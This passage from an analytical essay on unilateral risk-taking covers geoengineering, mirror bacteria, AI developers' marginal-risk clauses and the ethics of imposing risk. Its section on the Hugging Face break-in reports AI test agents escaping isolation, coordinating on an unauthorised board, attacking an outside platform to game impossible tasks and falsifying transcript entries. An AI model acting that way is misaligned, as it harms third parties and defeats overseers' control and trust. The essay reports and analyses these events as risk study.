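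No company has released enough material to change the world's temperature. Stardust's $60 million is less than 1% of the estimated $8 billion annual cost that Weitzman cited, so a free driver would more likely be a state, or a company working for one. Many scholars have called for an international agreement never to use solar geoengineering. The closest existing measure to a common limit is a nonbinding 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the United States is not a party to that convention. Make Sunsets showed that a small actor can start without permission, and that a government may make rules only afterwards.

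### Mirror-image bacteria

All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, but a mirror bacterium would use their right-handed mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and urged researchers not to try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

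The scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria gave no probability of disaster, and their argument hardly depended on one. No company sells mirror bacteria and no laboratory is about to be the first to make them, so researchers give up fairly little by stopping. In the formula for risk tolerance, g/(g + L), the gain g is small and the possible loss L is enormous, so even people with very different attitudes to risk may agree to stop. That may change as the technology gets closer and somebody finds a profitable use for it.

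In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. As Bostrom and colleagues describe, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. It is easier to ask people to wait a few months than to give up a technology indefinitely.

Under the 2026 American policy, the government will not fund the creation of mirror organisms. But according to the Chinese report, no government has yet banned it by law, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. A privately funded laboratory could still create mirror organisms, so restraint depends mainly on nobody wanting to make them.

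### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether following their principle of conformity would have helped in the past, because much important progress came from people who acted alone. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret and would have voted against the leak. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues add that Galileo, by the same principle, should perhaps have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for the argument.

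One of their replies is that people may remember successes more easily than failures, particularly if successes are rarer but more spectacular. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody has a list of all the mavericks who failed. Austin also shows that some failures become famous.

Another reply is that people in the past were usually too deferential to authority, and the unilateralist's curse might have done good by offsetting this. The draft also suggests that humanity may simply have been lucky. It would be surprising for thousands of separate bad bets to succeed, but if they all depended on whether science and innovation are broadly beneficial, they amounted to one large bet that happened to succeed.

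These last two explanations lead to different advice. If past dissenters were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If dissent corrected for too much conformity, removing that dissent could make matters worse unless the pressure to conform has weakened. Bostrom and colleagues think this pressure may have weakened in science, where prizes reward originality.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. People still defer to their friends and groups, and institutions still punish dissenters. Finding a better way of doing anything is already hard, and a general principle of conformity would make it harder. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that the dangers there are already widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone contribute little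 to them.

The rabbits and the flu experiments both count against that last claim. Austin didn't know his rabbits were dangerous, and flu experts looking at the same data disagreed by a factor of millions. But the essay makes a good case against applying the principle everywhere. Its heroes include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, which would have wasted only some time and chlorine if he had been wrong.

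Society can expect to gain from dissent when failures are small and successes can spread. Suppose each of a hundred mavericks has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth 50, and otherwise does harm of 1. Their expected net gain is 410 in total. If each also had a 0.1% chance of causing a shared catastrophe, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one would do so, wiping out those gains and everything else. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, that acting alone may be good until it suddenly becomes harmful. Another answered that every age has thought its own technology uniquely dangerous. That may be so, but Kent could find no serious study, before the one at Los Alamos, of how an experiment might end life on Earth.

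Some of the most admired dissenters refused to take part in something dangerous. The essay mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, then told colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. A limit on creating catastrophe risk might have applied to his decision to tell colleagues, but it would not have stopped him from quitting or silenced Galileo or Ellsberg.

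### What survivors can't see

All this evidence comes from a world that has survived so far. A world with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe would have had a 92% chance of surviving the roughly eighty years since the first atomic test, and one with a 1% yearly risk would have had a 45% chance. Our survival is therefore almost no evidence against the lower risk and only modest evidence against the higher one.

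Even that may overstate what survivors can learn. If a thousand worlds each faced a 1% yearly risk of a world-ending catastrophe, about 550 would have ended after eighty years. Historians in the other 450 would all report that no catastrophe had happened, as would historians in perfectly safe worlds. Some people argue that survival is still evidence of lower risk, because worlds with lower risk are more likely to survive. Others reply that survivors could never have observed anything else, so they should conclude nothing from having survived.

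The same problem affects the argument about dissenters. A history of bold innovators can include Austin, whose mistake people survived, but not someone who ended the world, because nobody would be left to write it. The Trinity test also didn't show that Compton's threshold was sensible. The world would almost certainly have survived a three-in-a-million risk, but it would also have had a 90% chance of surviving a one-in-ten risk. The best reason to think the test was safe is Konopinski's physics, which was equally good evidence the day before.

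Smaller accidents can provide more evidence about risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and laboratories caused outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These killed few people, but they show that containment fails. Physicists could check the collider's risk by looking at distant stars. If natural collisions created dangerous strangelets, astronomers should be able to see some stars turning into strange matter. A new technology usually has no long accident record and no natural equivalent to observe, so people have to judge its risk from theory, often a much weaker theory than Konopinski had.

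## What AI developers do when a rival accepts more risk

In the laboratory race, players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival did. Several AI companies' safety policies allow a similar response. They contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has already released a similarly dangerous system. If companies used these clauses freely, the least cautious developer would set the level of risk for all the others.

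### What the clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks from its models. The clause says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework soon singled out this clause.

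Anthropic's policy was stricter at first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. A footnote already allowed an exception if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

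Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

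| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the clause | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals |
| What the company may relax | The safeguards its own policy requires | Its adherence to the industry-wide recommendations |
| What it must disclose | That it is making an adjustment | How rivals compare, how the comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
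| What still limits it | It must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Its board and a separate body of trustees must approve if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause sets firmer limits, while Anthropic's requires much more explanation. Each company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. The third promise applies to models of any capability. If a competitor finds a better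 safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

None of these promises covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation in which a risk-tolerant developer matters most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it has not promised to. It revised the policy in April to state explicitly that it is free to pause in those situations (Anthropic, 2026).

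Other developers have made their caution conditional in less obvious ways. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved the highest risk rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that test, a model could receive a lower risk rating because a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

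These policies are still changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop, but it has added checks on its risk reporting since its February rewrite. Its trustees can now demand an outside review of its risk reports, and it must disclose when it has removed information from the public versions.

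### How small exceptions add up

The case for these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. In the example of ten principals, the nine careful ones could barely improve the world's chances even by giving up every risky activity. The argument is strongest when the danger is misuse. If one company's model will help somebody make a weapon, a second company's refusal does little to stop them. The second company loses customers by refusing, and if it falls far enough behind, it may also lose the ability to do useful safety research.

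The argument is much weaker for accidents. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is a separate source of danger, and a rival's carelessness does not make it safer. A developer's safeguards keep most of their value even when a rival has none, as with the two neighbouring countries and their reactors. A company that took OpenAI's condition about overall risk seriously would therefore relax its safeguards against misuse sooner than those against losing control.

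The case against the clauses is that each relaxation becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose company A releases a system that creates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, while B, C and D each create 0.1% and have clauses like OpenAI's. These three must stay safer than A, and they consider an increase of up to a quarter in the total risk too small to be meaningful.

| Step | That company's new yearly risk | Increase in the total | Total yearly risk |
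|---|---|---|---|
| A releases its system | 1% | – | 1.3% |
| B relaxes | 0.4% | 23% | 1.6% |
| C relaxes | 0.5% | 25% | 2.0% |
| D relaxes | 0.6% | 25% | 2.5% |

All three companies keep their promises, and none becomes as reckless as A, but the total risk nearly doubles. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years drops from 88% to 78%. A stricter definition of "meaningful" would slow the increase. If each company could raise the total by only 5%, three such increases would raise it by 16%.

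The problem is that C measures its increase from a total that B has already raised. If the three companies had to share a single increase of a quarter, the total could rise only to about 1.6%. This shared limit would be a risk budget, which no company can run alone because it would need to know how much the others had already used.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A developer can expose outsiders to danger without relaxing any written safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on an unreleased model, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

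About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to work at OpenAI for a total of six days.

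Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

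In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company told the police, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

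Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to refuse the risk. It was also fairly lucky that the harm was limited enough for it to detect and investigate the intrusion and publish its findings. If the agents had been able to do something irreversible, OpenAI's choices about how many to run and how securely to separate them would have exposed outsiders in the same way.

METR's account has some weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR admitted that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

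### Models that nobody can recall

SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that safety guardrails on leading Western models hindered Hugging Face's own investigation of an attack against it, and that the company ended up using a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own computers. In this case, an open release helped the victim of an attack when more cautious developers could not tell a defender from an attacker.

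Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act that one developer can take alone. The owner of a closed model can refuse suspicious users, monitor the rest, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and the new owners can retrain the model, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama. Anthropic's recommended precautions against help with biological weapons include protecting weights from theft, but a developer that publishes its weights gives everyone access to them.

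The unilateralist's curse fits open release well, because a single release makes the model available to everybody. Open release could also permanently trigger rivals' marginal-risk clauses. A company can add safeguards to a closed system, which removes rivals' reason for an exception, but nobody can add them to copies already on other people's computers.

Open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. In late 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese and some months behind. Evaluators have started to track how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for such abilities, lists a study of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced hacking skills.

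The longer open models take to match a closed model, the more the closed developer's caution can achieve against misuse. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in September. The closed model's safeguards give everyone else eight months to prepare. That may be long enough to fix a software flaw. If the danger is a weapon against which there is no defence, the safeguards only postpone it, unless somebody also persuades the open developer to hold back.

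### How well a developer knows its own risk

A company can use a marginal-risk clause honestly only if it knows how dangerous its own systems are. In February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic said its latest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. It also said that ruling out such a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

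Outside reviewers have had similar difficulty. METR's October 2026 review covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report about the danger that its models might pursue their own goals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

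The following month, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress (Zinner 2026: *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

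Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the November review, and competitors are unlikely to give each other anything similar. A company that wants to remain "more protective" than a rival must therefore compare an uncertain estimate of its own risk with an even less certain estimate of the rival's. If two companies are equally dangerous and each independently has an 80% chance of concluding that it is safer, both will conclude this 64% of the time. Each could then think itself entitled to an exception. This confidence in being safer underlies the "saviour premium" in Tan's model, in which a company hurries because it trusts itself more than its rival.

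### Developers that held back

Several AI companies have held back valuable products while competitors carried on, so the least cautious developer does not always set the level of risk for the rest. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but it was less clear how much better it was at finding them. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The organisations with early access had about two months' head start.

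After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, The Stack reported. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was also concerned by early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's own policy. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said it would need stronger safeguards.

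In November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it because the protections against misuse were not good enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company might extend the delay in January. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new model to help train later ones.

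These delays do set companies back, but they are short. A six-week delay may matter much more to a company that is three weeks ahead than to one that is three months ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it has a clear lead, which is when waiting does it the least harm. A company would face a harder test if a less careful rival overtook it and it had to decide whether to keep waiting.

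Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that careful companies can make others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If so, the most cautious developer also has some influence over how much risk other developers accept.

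Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the benefit does not justify the acceleration. He says Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safeguards, and that even the best safeguards are still woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

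Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. If a careful leader's example cuts the risk from every company by 20%, but the faster race raises that risk by 25%, the two effects cancel exactly. The hiring example is evidence that the first effect exists, but Amodei had an obvious interest in seeing that effect.

### Risk tolerance, competition or error

Error, rather than unusual recklessness at OpenAI, explains much of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not mean to set impossible tasks or let its agents communicate. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If one company's appetite for risk were the cause, its competitors should have had far fewer incidents. Companies that train similar systems in similar ways may share the same blind spots, or the same pressure to test quickly.

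OpenAI's decision to stop training afterwards is also more consistent with a mistake than a gamble, because a company that had knowingly accepted the risk would have had less reason to change course when things went wrong. But bad publicity could also have led OpenAI to stop, and the company has not published an estimate of the danger it thought it was accepting before the test.

Competition better explains the changes to Anthropic's policy. The company says it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone because rivals might not meet them. A behaves the same way in the example of two racing rivals, joining the race only because B is less concerned about ruin. But a company that had become more willing to gamble could give the same explanation as an excuse. One way to tell the two apart is to see what the company does once its rivals accept the stricter promise too. If it was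 only reacting to them, it should restore the promise, whereas a more risk-tolerant company would look for another reason not to.

Open releases are harder to interpret. A developer might publish its weights because it thinks the danger is small, because it wants to win customers from richer rivals, or because it believes concentrating AI in a few companies is more dangerous. Only a developer that thought the danger was large and published anyway would clearly have a high risk tolerance. Restraint is also ambiguous. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview may have come from a low risk tolerance, but a company with a high tolerance might have done the same to avoid blame for the first major attack carried out with its model.

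## Whether imposing a risk wrongs people who are never harmed

Hugging Face had an obvious complaint about OpenAI's test, because the agents broke into its systems. If the attack had failed, Hugging Face would have lost nothing, and it is harder to say whether OpenAI would still have wronged it. The same question arises for share preservation if principals may do as they like until they harm somebody. If the tenth principal runs its 5% risk of shared catastrophe for a year and nothing happens, the other nine still have 11% of the world each and may never learn of the risk.

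Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger has surely done something wrong, even if the gun doesn't fire. But drivers also create a small chance of killing each pedestrian they pass, and hardly anyone thinks they wrong all those pedestrians.

### Nozick's difficulty with risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a famous defence of individual rights against interference, Robert Nozick found risk a serious problem for his theory. He considered the idea that an act violates someone's rights once its expected harm, the probability of harm times its size, reaches a fixed amount. But in his tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the amount could hardly be more than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one penny. A regular driver probably imposes more risk than that on each neighbour over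 a year.

Critics object that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict freedom. They call this the problem of paralysis, which Holm (2016) examines in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, accepts that such a right would have this effect but denies that imposing risk is morally neutral. Pollution raises the same difficulty, because an absolute right to property would rule out a chimney whose smoke drifts over the neighbours' land without their consent. Railton (1985) argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that theories of natural property rights, usually associated with leaving business alone, look very different when applied to pollution.

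Nozick listed three ways to treat a risky act. Society can ban it, even if nobody gets hurt. It can allow it as long as the actor compensates anyone who is harmed. Or it can allow it as long as the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they are harmed.

A ban on creating any chance of catastrophe would stop the nine careful principals as well as the tenth. Compensation after a catastrophe is useless if nobody survives to pay or be paid. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to their compensation in advance to a company that buys many such rights, and enjoy the money while alive. But a shared catastrophe would destroy the company too, so the company would pay nothing for the right because it could never collect.

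Paying everyone in advance for bearing the risk is at least possible. But if a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1% annual risk would mean paying each person $10,000 a year, or about $3.4 trillion a year for the United States alone. Even the careful principals probably couldn't afford that.

Nozick also saw that acts which are individually almost harmless can add up to a serious danger. Banning them all would be excessive, so somebody has to decide which to allow, and a society without a central authority has nobody entitled to decide. He hoped that a market-like mechanism might solve the problem without anyone planning it, but he had none to offer. He called one scheme for tradable pollution permits elegant, but regretted that someone would still have to choose the total, as someone would with a risk budget.

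### Fair exchanges of risk

Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses, thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to drive, build and travel. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians benefit from a system that allows driving, but the sleeping stranger gets nothing from the game of roulette.

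By this standard, the tenth principal treats the others unfairly, because it imposes a 5% risk on each of them while each imposes only 0.1% on it. Hansson's condition that the system must benefit the people exposed is also essential, because if all ten created a 5% risk, the exchange would be equal but they would probably all be dead within two years.

Nozick noticed that exchanges of this kind are unfair to children, who may die from other people's risks before they are old enough to impose any. People not yet born are even worse off, because a catastrophe now would prevent them from ever existing and they can't impose any risk on us in return.

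### Whether exposure is itself a harm

If exposing people to risk harmed them, limits on harm would already cover gambles that turn out well. Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one lowers their welfare even if the bad outcome never happens. John Oberdiek bases a similar view on freedom, because he thinks risks generally reduce people's safe options. For example, someone who lays a trap on a path takes away other people's option of walking there safely, even if they all go another way.

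Rowe rejects both arguments in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021). In one of Rowe's examples, Beth points a loaded gun at Adam, who suspects nothing, and connects the gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew that ball 13 would not come out would pay nothing to remove the risk, which suggests that the risk alone does not harm Adam.

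Oberdiek judges risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have. In another of Rowe's examples, Beth loads a blank by mistake and plays Russian roulette with Adam. She reasonably believes he has a one-in-six chance of dying, but her belief doesn't make his bench any less safe. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell also doubted that risk reduces autonomy in the way Oberdiek describes. The lost options are especially hard to identify when the person at risk is asleep.

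Adding the harm of the risk to the harm of the outcome also creates a problem. Suppose two people suffer identical electric shocks, one after a 50% risk of a shock and the other after a 25% risk. If risk were a separate harm, the first person would have suffered more harm overall, which seems wrong.

These are good reasons to doubt that risk is a harm, but Rowe still thinks Beth wrongs Adam. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary may do no harm and still wrong the stranger. One suggestion is that people have a right that others not make it too easy for them to come to harm. That explains what is wrong with Russian roulette, but it is unclear whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe makes harm "too easy".

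Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators have no good moral reason to set priorities by risk when risk means a long-run frequency. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no such frequency, so any moral claim against being exposed to it would have to depend on how likely the evidence makes it.

### The argument from shares

People who want to preserve shares have another way to object to the gamble, which doesn't require them to call risk a harm:

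1. Each principal is entitled to keep its share of the future, as well as what it owns today.
2. A share of an uncertain future is worth its size times the chance that the future arrives.
3. A gamble with a probability p of shared catastrophe reduces that chance by a fraction p for everyone.
4. The gamble therefore takes a fraction p of the value of every share, however it turns out.
5. Taking part of what someone is entitled to, without consent, infringes that person's claim.

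In the example of ten principals, if the tenth takes a gamble with a 5% chance of destroying the world, each of the other nine loses an expected 0.55 percentage points of the world, or 4.95 points altogether. The tenth owns 1% of the world, so its own expected loss is only 0.05 points, and the others' combined loss is almost five times its entire share. Giving them that share would not make up the loss, because they would need 99/0.95, or about 104%, of a world that survived to break even.

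Principals can't be entitled to a guaranteed share of the future, because nobody was ever sure of having a future. At most, they are entitled to the chance of a share that they would have had without the gambler. Someone who thinks people own only their present possessions would reject even that, but would also have to give up much of what makes share preservation attractive.

Multiplying a share by its chance of arriving treats the share like a lottery ticket. If someone tampers with a lottery so that your ticket has only a 95% chance of entering the draw, they have taken something from you even if the ticket goes in. This is true even though Rowe's perfect predictor might say you lost nothing, because a perfect predictor would also say that a losing ticket was worthless before the draw, and stealing that ticket would still be theft.

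Deciding whose probability to use is harder. An optimist takes very little from anyone if the gambler's own estimate counts. If only the physical facts count, the Trinity test took nothing, because the atmosphere was never going to burn. The best available evidence seems a fairer standard, but experts can read the same evidence very differently, as the flu researchers did. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, adds that experts are sometimes wrong, and that this possibility may be a large part of the risk for everyone else.

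The gamble may also make the world richer. If success would make it 10% richer and everyone kept the same fraction, each of the nine could expect 11% × 1.1 × 0.95, or about 11.5% of the original world, so they would gain on average. They would lose on average only if success would make the world less than about 5.3% richer, or if they didn't get their share of the increase. But many people would want far more than 5.3% to accept the risk, as the break-even calculations showed. And an owner can reasonably object to a forced sale even at a good price. Nozick distinguished compensation that leaves people only just glad something happened from the higher price they might have negotiated beforehand.

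The weakest step in the argument from shares is the move from a loss of value to an infringed claim. A new restaurant can ruin the one next door without wronging its owner. Nozick accepted that acts may make other people worse off as long as they don't infringe those people's rights. A gamble with catastrophe differs from competition because the catastrophe would kill people. So the argument depends on the ordinary view that killing people wrongs them, and on the further view that it is wrong to risk killing them. It offers a measure of what the gambler takes, but it doesn't by itself prove that taking it is wrong.

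The argument also applies to careful principals, since they take a little from everyone. One could answer, in the spirit of Hansson and Fried, by comparing what each principal takes with what it loses. The table gives both in percentage points of the world, adding up the separate risks.

| Principal | Takes from others | Loses to others |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine, if the tenth creates 5% | 0.089 | 0.638 |
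| The tenth, at 5% | 4.95 | 0.009 |
| Each of the nine, if all ten create 0.1% | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| The tenth, at 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.009 |

Even with a common ceiling of 0.1%, the tenth imposes eleven times as much expected loss on the others as they impose on it, because it has less at stake. Suppose a principal holds a share s of the total wealth and creates a risk p, and the risks of all principals add up to P. It imposes an expected loss of p(1 − s) on the others, and they impose s(P − p) on it. These are equal when p = sP, so a balanced exchange would divide the total risk in proportion to wealth. With a total of 1%, the nine could create 0.11% each and the tenth only 0.01%.

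Many people would find this hard to accept. Playing Russian roulette with a pauper is as bad as playing it with a billionaire, but the same reasoning implies that a gamble takes almost nothing from someone who owns almost nothing. Measuring losses by shares leaves out people's equal claim not to be killed, whatever they own.

### Prospects and outcomes

The argument from shares relies on evaluating a gamble by each person's prospects beforehand. Jones's models do too, so they treat a 1% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in a hundred. One could instead evaluate a gamble by its possible outcomes for the whole population.

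People who judge by outcomes can still disagree. Some would choose the certain deaths because humanity would survive, while others would prefer the 99% chance that nobody dies.

*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) gives a case in which the two approaches conflict although nobody's life is at stake. The table shows a simplified version. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the ticket and the choice between two options, E and F, determine how much welfare two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, get.

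| Ticket | Afryea under E | Beom-seok under E | Afryea under F | Beom-seok under F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 90–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose both people are cautious and value each option by starting with its worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. Afryea values E at 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.99, and F at 1. Beom-seok values E at 0.012 and F at 0.02, so both prefer F. Yet whichever ticket comes up, E and F give the same two amounts of welfare and differ at most in who gets which. Anyone who cares only about how much welfare there is and how equally people share it therefore has no reason to choose F. Mogensen argues that respect for the two people's attitudes to risk is a reason to choose it.

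### Whose attitude to risk should count

In Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a patient faces a choice between losing two years of life for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble's average loss is only 1.8 years, but a cautious patient might reasonably refuse it. Thoma considers three rules for a doctor who has to choose for the patient. The doctor might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, required to use one particular attitude, or required to use the patient's. Thoma finds the case for using the patient's attitude strongest if people care about risk for its own sake. If caution is only a way of pursuing their other goals, a bolder doctor may still serve those goals.

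A company that gambles with everyone's future according to its own risk tolerance can justify this only by the first of these rules, which allows acting on any reasonable attitude to risk. That rule is harder to defend for the company than for the doctor, because the doctor is at least trying to help the patient.

The philosopher Lara Buchak would follow people's own attitudes to risk where we know them, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude within reason. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) uses this principle in an argument about fairness, and Buchak has since applied it to decisions that affect future generations. Richard Pettigrew showed that the principle can rank extinction above survival, although it seems to support strict limits on catastrophe risk. Buchak suggests that counting the worse half of the possibilities five times as heavily as the better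 half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −30, and extinction is worth 0. The future's average value is 35, but with Buchak's weights it is worth 5/6 × (−30) + 1/6 × 100, or about −8, which is worse than extinction. Pettigrew took such results as a reason to distrust this way of setting priorities.

Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes means considering each person's prospects, and somebody who might never exist has no well-defined prospects. If so, we can't use the principle to decide how cautious to be on behalf of people whose existence depends on our choice. The principle still applies to people alive now, and the Australian survey gives some idea of their attitudes.

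But those people disagree about a risk they all share, so nobody can act on everyone's attitude at once. Thoma mentions a proposal by Scharding that a public risk is justified if someone with the population's average attitude to risk would accept it. For the five voters in the earlier example, the average preferred risk is about 1.4%, which is higher than four of the five want. Pettigrew would give extra weight to cautious people's attitudes.

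AI agents raise a related problem, because an agent may be acting for one user or carrying out a policy for many. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this distinction can change how much risk an agent should take. Suppose AI agents choose treatments for 10,000 patients whose results are independent. Together, the patients would lose 20,000 years of life with the safe treatment and almost certainly about 18,000 with the risky one. A single patient has good reason to be cautious, but a designer who looks at the total has much less. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?* (2021) explains that this difference can arise even when one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

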